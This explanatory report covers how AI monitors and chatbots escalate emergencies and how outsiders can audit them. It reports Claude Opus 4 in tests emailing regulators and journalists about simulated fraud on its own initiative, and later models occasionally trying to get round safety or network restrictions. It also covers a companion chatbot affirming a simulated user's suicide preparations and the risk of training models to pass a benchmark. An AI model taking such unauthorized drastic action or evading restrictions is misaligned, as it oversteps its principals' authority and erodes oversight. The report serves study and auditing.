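In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes, in tests, contacted outsiders about apparent wrongdoing. In one test, the model was an assistant at a simulated drug company and found documents about a plan to hide 55 serious side effects from regulators. It emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and a government inspector, copying the financial regulator and the news organisation ProPublica. It did this in a single turn, before the simulated user could intervene.

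The test gave the model an email tool and told it to act boldly and follow its conscience. Anthropic saw similar but milder behaviour with subtler instructions. Software found surprising high-impact actions in 58 of 414 test conversations with Opus 4, and in 36 to 45 of 414 with each of three other Claude models. These actions included more than contacting outsiders, and the auditors had designed many of the conversations to provoke bad behaviour, so these counts are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

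Anthropic wrote that such reporting might be appropriate in principle but could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. Serious fraud, like planned attacks, is also rare, so even a model that seldom made mistakes could send mostly false reports. Opus 4 skipped every less drastic step, such as asking a question or telling the company's legal department.

Later models seem to do better. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, reports a dramatic reduction in unwanted high-stakes actions, a category broader than reporting people to outsiders, with no increase in needless refusals. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model yet on these tests. During the company's internal use, the model occasionally tried to get around safety or network restrictions to finish the user's task, in fewer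 than 0.01% of the responses checked. Tests can still miss problems. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing incidents during cybersecurity tests.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's principles for its model, says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle once other options have run out. For now, though, it says Claude should basically rule this out without authorization, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can still object, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel set up by someone with the authority to do so. It should also refer users to emergency services when a life is at risk.

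OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, contained similar guidance in 2025. Models were supposed to try to prevent imminent harm by giving safety information to the people in the conversation, but not to look for such situations or take drastic action independently. Neither document stops the companies from reporting users. In the Florida case, Anthropic's reviewers, not the chatbot, contacted law enforcement.

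This arrangement is right for home monitors too. A monitor that calls the neighbour because its owner agreed to that in advance is using an authorized channel, whereas one that emails her doctor about her drinking on its own initiative is doing what Opus 4 did. But a model may have nobody safe to alert, for example when the person who set up the monitor is hurting her. The model's makers should therefore provide a channel to trained reviewers that the buyer can't see or switch off.

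### How sensitive should an AI therapist be?

*Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register et al., 2025) considers this question using the example of an AI therapist, which could be quicker or slower than a human one to report that a patient may harm someone. If it reports too readily, it breaks confidentiality needlessly, and if it is too slow, it may fail to warn people in danger. Patients may also find it hard to judge how readily it will report them, and so withhold things it would have kept confidential.

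They don't suggest a threshold, and matching a typical human therapist is a doubtful target because many therapists misunderstand their own state's law. A company could instead publish a few dozen short examples of what its system would and wouldn't report, so that a patient could find one similar to their own situation. It would have to test each new version of the model on those examples, because a different model may respond differently to the same words.

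Some people may talk to an AI therapist because no human is listening, which Register and colleagues count as a possible benefit. Any alert reduces that benefit. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, a 2023 ethics paper, considers having the chatbot alert the patient's own therapist, who then decides whether to tell the authorities. The therapist can ask the patient what they meant, which a company's reviewer usually can't. But asking takes time in an emergency, and the therapist may be unavailable at 3 am. The monitor therefore needs a backup recipient, such as a crisis team.

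## How can outsiders check whether escalation works?

Outsiders can audit a company's policy or its results. A policy audit covers the company's written rules and whether staff follow them. The comparison of six AI companies' public documents was an audit of this kind. A results audit counts missed emergencies, false alerts and the people whom alerts helped or harmed. The testers who posed as suicidal teenagers and waited for alerts to reach parent accounts were auditing results. A policy audit alone might miss a bad threshold. OpenAI says that Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations in 2025 did not meet its threshold for telling the police, so an auditor who checked only whether staff had applied that threshold correctly might have approved the decision not to tell them.

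### What the log should contain

Cheon and colleagues divide a police referral into detection, review, referral and later use. A log for any monitor could follow roughly the same order, as in this invented entry for a fall.

| Stage | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Time, sensor, model version, estimated probability, threshold | 02:14, bedroom radar, version 4.2, 12%, threshold 5% |
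| Check-in | Question and reply | No answer within 30 seconds |
| Review | Reviewer, decision, reason, time taken | Reviewer 17 approved the alert after 40 seconds |
| Alert | Recipient, message, when they opened it | Neighbour, standard fall message, 02:17 |
| Outcome | What the recipient found, and what happened later | On the floor, unhurt; no hospital visit within 30 days |

The log should record the model version and threshold, because without them an auditor couldn't tell whether a rise in missed falls came from a software update or an icy month. It should also include the cases that a reviewer dismissed and those that never reached a reviewer. A sensor that estimates risk every second makes 86,400 estimates a day, so the company could keep only the highest from each hour, plus a full entry for any estimate just below the threshold.

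*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from poor human oversight. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a log that contained only "account closed" would not have shown the two reviewers' alleged recommendation to contact the authorities.

### Keeping logs without storing conversations

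None of the entries above needs a recording or transcript. The company can replace names with random numbers and store the key that links them elsewhere. The log would still be sensitive, since "suicide risk, 02:14" could do a lot of harm if an employer or a violent ex-husband linked it to a name. Courts can also demand stored records, as they did with Van Rootselaar's chats.

But an auditor can't tell from codes alone whether a reviewer was right to dismiss a case. The company could keep the original material for a small random sample of cases, encrypt it so that only the auditor can open it, and delete it after the audit. A sample of 600 flagged cases is enough to estimate the share of false flags to within about four percentage points, however many cases the company flags.

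Software can also reduce how many conversations people have to read. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. They had a language model read them all first, and clinicians then read fewer than 1,000. Users may still object to a second model searching their conversations, so the company should tell them in advance.

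A company might be tempted to edit its log after a death. To expose such edits, each entry can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters that entry's text. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor every day, it can't rewrite old entries unnoticed.

### Which results to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
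|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value by recipient | Real alerts as a share of all alerts to that kind of recipient | Recipients may not report what they found |
| Missed cases | Real problems without an alert, per 1,000 people a year | Nobody checks most cases without an alert |
| Time to review | Minutes from flag to decision | An average can hide a few very long waits |
| Alerts per recipient per week | Alerts sent, divided by recipients and weeks | One relative may get most of them |
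| Share acted on | Alerts that led to a call, visit or treatment, as a share of all alerts | Some recipients are right not to act |
| Harm after an alert | Arrests, forced hospital stays, lost jobs or violence, per 1,000 alerts | People who suffer harm may not complain |

A single accuracy figure for all recipients can hide a high rate of false alerts to one of them. Suppose a company sends 900 alerts to relatives, of which 315 are real, and 100 to the police, of which five are real. Its overall positive predictive value is 32%, but only 5% of its police referrals are correct.

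A median review time can hide long delays. On the children's ward in Philadelphia, the typical response barely slowed after many alarms, but the slowest quarter became far slower. A company should therefore publish how long the slowest 5% of reviews take as well as the median.

Data on harm after an alert is probably the hardest to collect, because the company often loses contact with the monitored person. The company could ask the person a few weeks later what the recipient did and whether they would want the same alert again. If the recipient might be abusive, a third party should contact the person privately to ask these questions.

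### Errors that affect some groups more

A monitor can work well on average but badly for people who speak or move differently from those in its training data. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech recognisers got about 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Speech recognition has improved since then, but an auditor should still check whether a smart speaker recognises a call for help in a strong regional dialect. A detector of slurred speech might keep sending false alerts about a man with cerebral palsy, and a fall detector trained on people who walk might miss someone who slides out of a wheelchair.

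Auditors should compare sensitivity and the number of false alerts per person across groups. Positive predictive value is a poor basis for this comparison because it depends on the base rate, which may differ between groups.

These comparisons are slow because the events are rare. An auditor needs about 100 real cases from each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap between 90% sensitivity in one and 75% in the other. If each person has an average of one serious fall every three years, collecting those cases means monitoring 1,000 people in each group for nearly four months. Actors from both groups could stage that many falls in a week, though staged falls differ from real ones.

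The company also has to know who belongs to which group, which may mean collecting data on disability or ethnicity. A 2026 amendment to the European Union's AI Act extends the legal basis for some data processing that detects bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). People could instead volunteer this information to the auditor, so that the company never gets it.

### What a clean sample can rule out

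Suppose an auditor checks 300 random cases in which the monitor sent no alert and finds no missed emergencies. If 1% of such cases were missed emergencies, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true share of missed emergencies among such cases is below about 1%. When a check finds no misses, the rule of three estimates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of cases checked.

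| Cases checked, with no misses | Upper limit on the share missed | Possible misses in a million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Checking 30,000 cases at ten minutes each would take one person about two and a half years. The auditor can save time by oversampling the cases just below the threshold. If 10,000 of the million cases are in that range, checking 300 of them and finding no misses rules out more than about 100 misses in the range. These checks provide almost no evidence about the other 990,000 cases, which may include emergencies that the software never recognised as risky.

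The audit of the chatbot Ash used both kinds of sample. Ash is supposed to give a crisis line to anyone who mentions suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with a separate classifier as a second safeguard. The auditing model screened each of the 20,000 conversations four times and flagged 800. The classifier had already detected 456 of these. Clinicians read the remaining 344, found 80 that involved real risk, and confirmed that Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80.

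All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. They make up 0.015% of all conversations, 0.38% of the flagged ones, or 3.75% of the real cases the classifier missed. Stamatis and colleagues emphasise the 0.38%, but the 3.75% better indicates how often the chatbot fails when the classifier doesn't detect the risk.

Oversampling found no failures among 318 borderline conversations, which the auditing model had flagged in only one or two of its four readings. This puts the upper limit on the failure rate in that group at 0.94%. The model had flagged each of the three failures in at least three readings. The signs of risk in those three conversations were fairly clear to a model looking for them, and the problem was Ash's response.

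Clinicians also read 600 random conversations without knowing how the model had rated them. They found real risk in six, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, fewer than 0.5% of all conversations are failures. But 594 of the 600 conversations didn't call for crisis resources, so that figure doesn't show how often Ash fails people at risk. For those people, six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

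The larger flagged sample makes such a low rate unlikely, but only if the auditing model rarely misses anyone. The direct evidence that it rarely does comes from the same six conversations, all of which it flagged. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, so an outside group should repeat the audit with a bigger random sample. The audit also counted offering a crisis line as a success without checking whether anyone used it.

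### Working backwards from hospital and death records

One Ash user had a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. The classifier didn't react when later messages contained only the code. A clinician who read only one of those later conversations might have missed the danger too.

An auditor can find missed alerts by starting with people who came to harm. With users' consent, a trusted third party could match a company's users to ambulance calls, hospital visits for broken hips or suicide attempts, and death certificates, then check whether the monitor had sent an alert. It should use scrambled identifiers so that the company doesn't learn anyone's diagnosis and the hospital doesn't learn who told a chatbot about suicide.

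These records let an auditor check the software without relying on its own estimates. They will still miss a woman who spent two hours on the floor and never went to hospital. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so about 140 of a million typical users would die this way each year, and some of them would never have mentioned suicide to the chatbot. The auditor should count those people separately from people whose messages contained signs that the software missed, because a better detector could help only the second group.

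### Staged tests

In a staged test, the tester knows the right answer and can simulate hundreds of emergencies without waiting for real ones. But mental health crises are rare in most tests of health AI. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that self-harm and suicidal thoughts together made up less than 0.7% of the queries in the benchmarks it examined. Only nine of the 73 queries about suicidal thoughts came from benchmarks based on conversation.

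Tests should include long conversations because chatbots often handle a single crisis message well but struggle over several turns, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026). On two older benchmarks, Ash and six general-purpose models all scored close to 100%, so those tests no longer show which system is safer. Longer tests can still find serious failures. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a simulated elderly widow told a companion chatbot about her preparations for suicide. The chatbot called the preparations "loving" and "practical" and gave no crisis line in 20 turns. The researchers chose this conversation to illustrate a type of failure, so it doesn't show how common such replies are.

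Developers can cheaply repeat automated tests after every update. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played vulnerable users in conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, including Sonnet 4.5. Simulated users tend to be more agreeable than real ones, and few would invent a private code. VERA-MH, the suicide-risk rubric, is open source, so outsiders can use it too, but developers could train their models to pass it.

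The scoring software needs checking as well. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 1,680 trials and counts missed emergencies separately from other errors. The scoring software at first failed to read nine answers, which the researchers could recover only because they had saved the text as well as the scores.

Auditors should test the whole route to the recipient, including human review. They could mix staged cases with real ones without telling reviewers which are which, and send any alerts from the staged cases to people who have agreed to take part. An ambulance service or police force should never get a staged alert unless it has agreed to the test.

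### Trials before and after launch

The safest way to begin is to run the software silently, so that it estimates risks and records the alerts it would have sent but sends none. The Nobi lamps had a learning mode of this kind, and the cameras in the Australian trucks first recorded fatigue without alerting anyone. A silent period shows how many alerts staff would get and whether the estimated probabilities are right for that building, but not whether the alerts would help. Before each update, a company can run the new version silently beside the old one and study the cases where their results differ.

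During silent running, the software could record a fall without alerting anyone, leaving the person on the floor. Ordinary care must therefore continue as before, and anyone watching the results live should act on a clear emergency, even if this spoils some of the data.

To measure benefit, a company can switch the alerts on at different sites in random order, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one at four South Korean hospitals. All four began with their usual warning scores and switched one at a time to VUNO's cardiac-arrest software. The trial ended in March 2026, and its main results are due in 2027. Each hospital's threshold was set to produce about as many alerts as its old system, so any benefit should come from better alerts rather than more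 of them.

Every site eventually gets the software, which makes the design easier for hospitals to accept. But the trial has only four hospitals, so a staffing change at one could distort the result. The researchers assumed that 6.7% of flagged patients would have a cardiac arrest under usual care, but the figure was only 1–2% in the earlier Korean trial of cardiac-arrest alerts. If the rate is that low again, the new trial may have too few arrests for a clear answer. Several of its authors work for VUNO.

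A company can also randomly assign households that agree to take part to an alert threshold of, say, 2% or 6% risk. Both groups get an alert above 6% and neither gets one below 2%, so the trial affects only cases in between. Comparing those cases between the groups would show whether the extra alerts help. A company that doesn't want to randomise could compare cases just above and just below its existing threshold. If that threshold is 5%, people at 4.9% and 5.1% face almost the same risk, but only the second group gets an alert. This method needs many more cases, because only those close to the threshold count.

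Withholding an alert is unethical when there is good reason to think the alert would help. Kim and colleagues kept the usual warning scores in their comparison group because removing them from patients at risk would violate equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty about which option is better. The same principle rules out withholding an alert about a fall that a reviewer has seen. It also applies to people who have come to rely on a monitor. If a daughter stopped her nightly phone calls because the sensors would alert her, secretly turning off some alerts would leave her mother worse off than before the sensors were installed.

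### What regulators require in 2026

Rules for medical devices focus on known harm. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that could do so if they recurred, normally within 30 days. The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, covers how an alarm signals its urgency. Neither sets a maximum rate of false alarms. A missed alarm appears in the injury reports only if someone realises that the device should have sounded.

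Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, though most take effect in 2027. All require companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps when signs of crisis are repeated or severe.

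California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) is already in force. From July 2027, it will also require companies to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and to describe their protocols. The law limits the report to listed items, which don't include false alerts or missed cases. If a company's referrals double, the public won't know whether its users became more distressed, it gained more users or it lowered its threshold for referring them.

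A second Californian law, Adam's Law, adds independent audits. Most of its duties begin in July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). When a company judges that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer the child a quick connection to a crisis line. It may alert the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child.

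The first audits are due by 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Under the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), auditors check whether a company has set up policies and followed them. They must also document how the company tested its safeguards, but the law sets no error rates to measure, so this is mainly a policy audit. The company publishes only a high-level summary. An earlier version, described by the California Legislature, would have given researchers anonymised audit data, but the final law omits this plan.

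Adam's Law also requires companies to keep some conversations for at least three years, but only after they have notified a parent or learned that a child died or seriously harmed themselves. Those records will help investigators with known cases, but not auditors looking for children whom the software missed and whose harm the company never heard about. The law excludes basic voice assistants, so it doesn't cover most smart speakers and fall sensors.

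The EU's rules are closer to what an auditor needs. Under *Article 12* of the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep these logs for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, requires otherwise. Organisations that use the systems, such as care homes, have a similar duty. But the 2026 amendment delayed the logging duty until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, which could include medical monitors. Many home monitors may not count as high-risk.

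### What companies publish

Some companies publish useful but partial data. Google has released the false-call rate from its pulse-detection research, and Ash's maker has published its failures. OpenAI has not said how many Trusted Contact alerts it sends or how many are false, and little is publicly known about companies' referrals to police.

A yearly report could give the number of alerts sent to each kind of recipient, the share that were correct, the harm that followed, and an estimate of missed cases with upper and lower limits. These totals would not help an attacker avoid detection, unlike details of what triggers a police referral.
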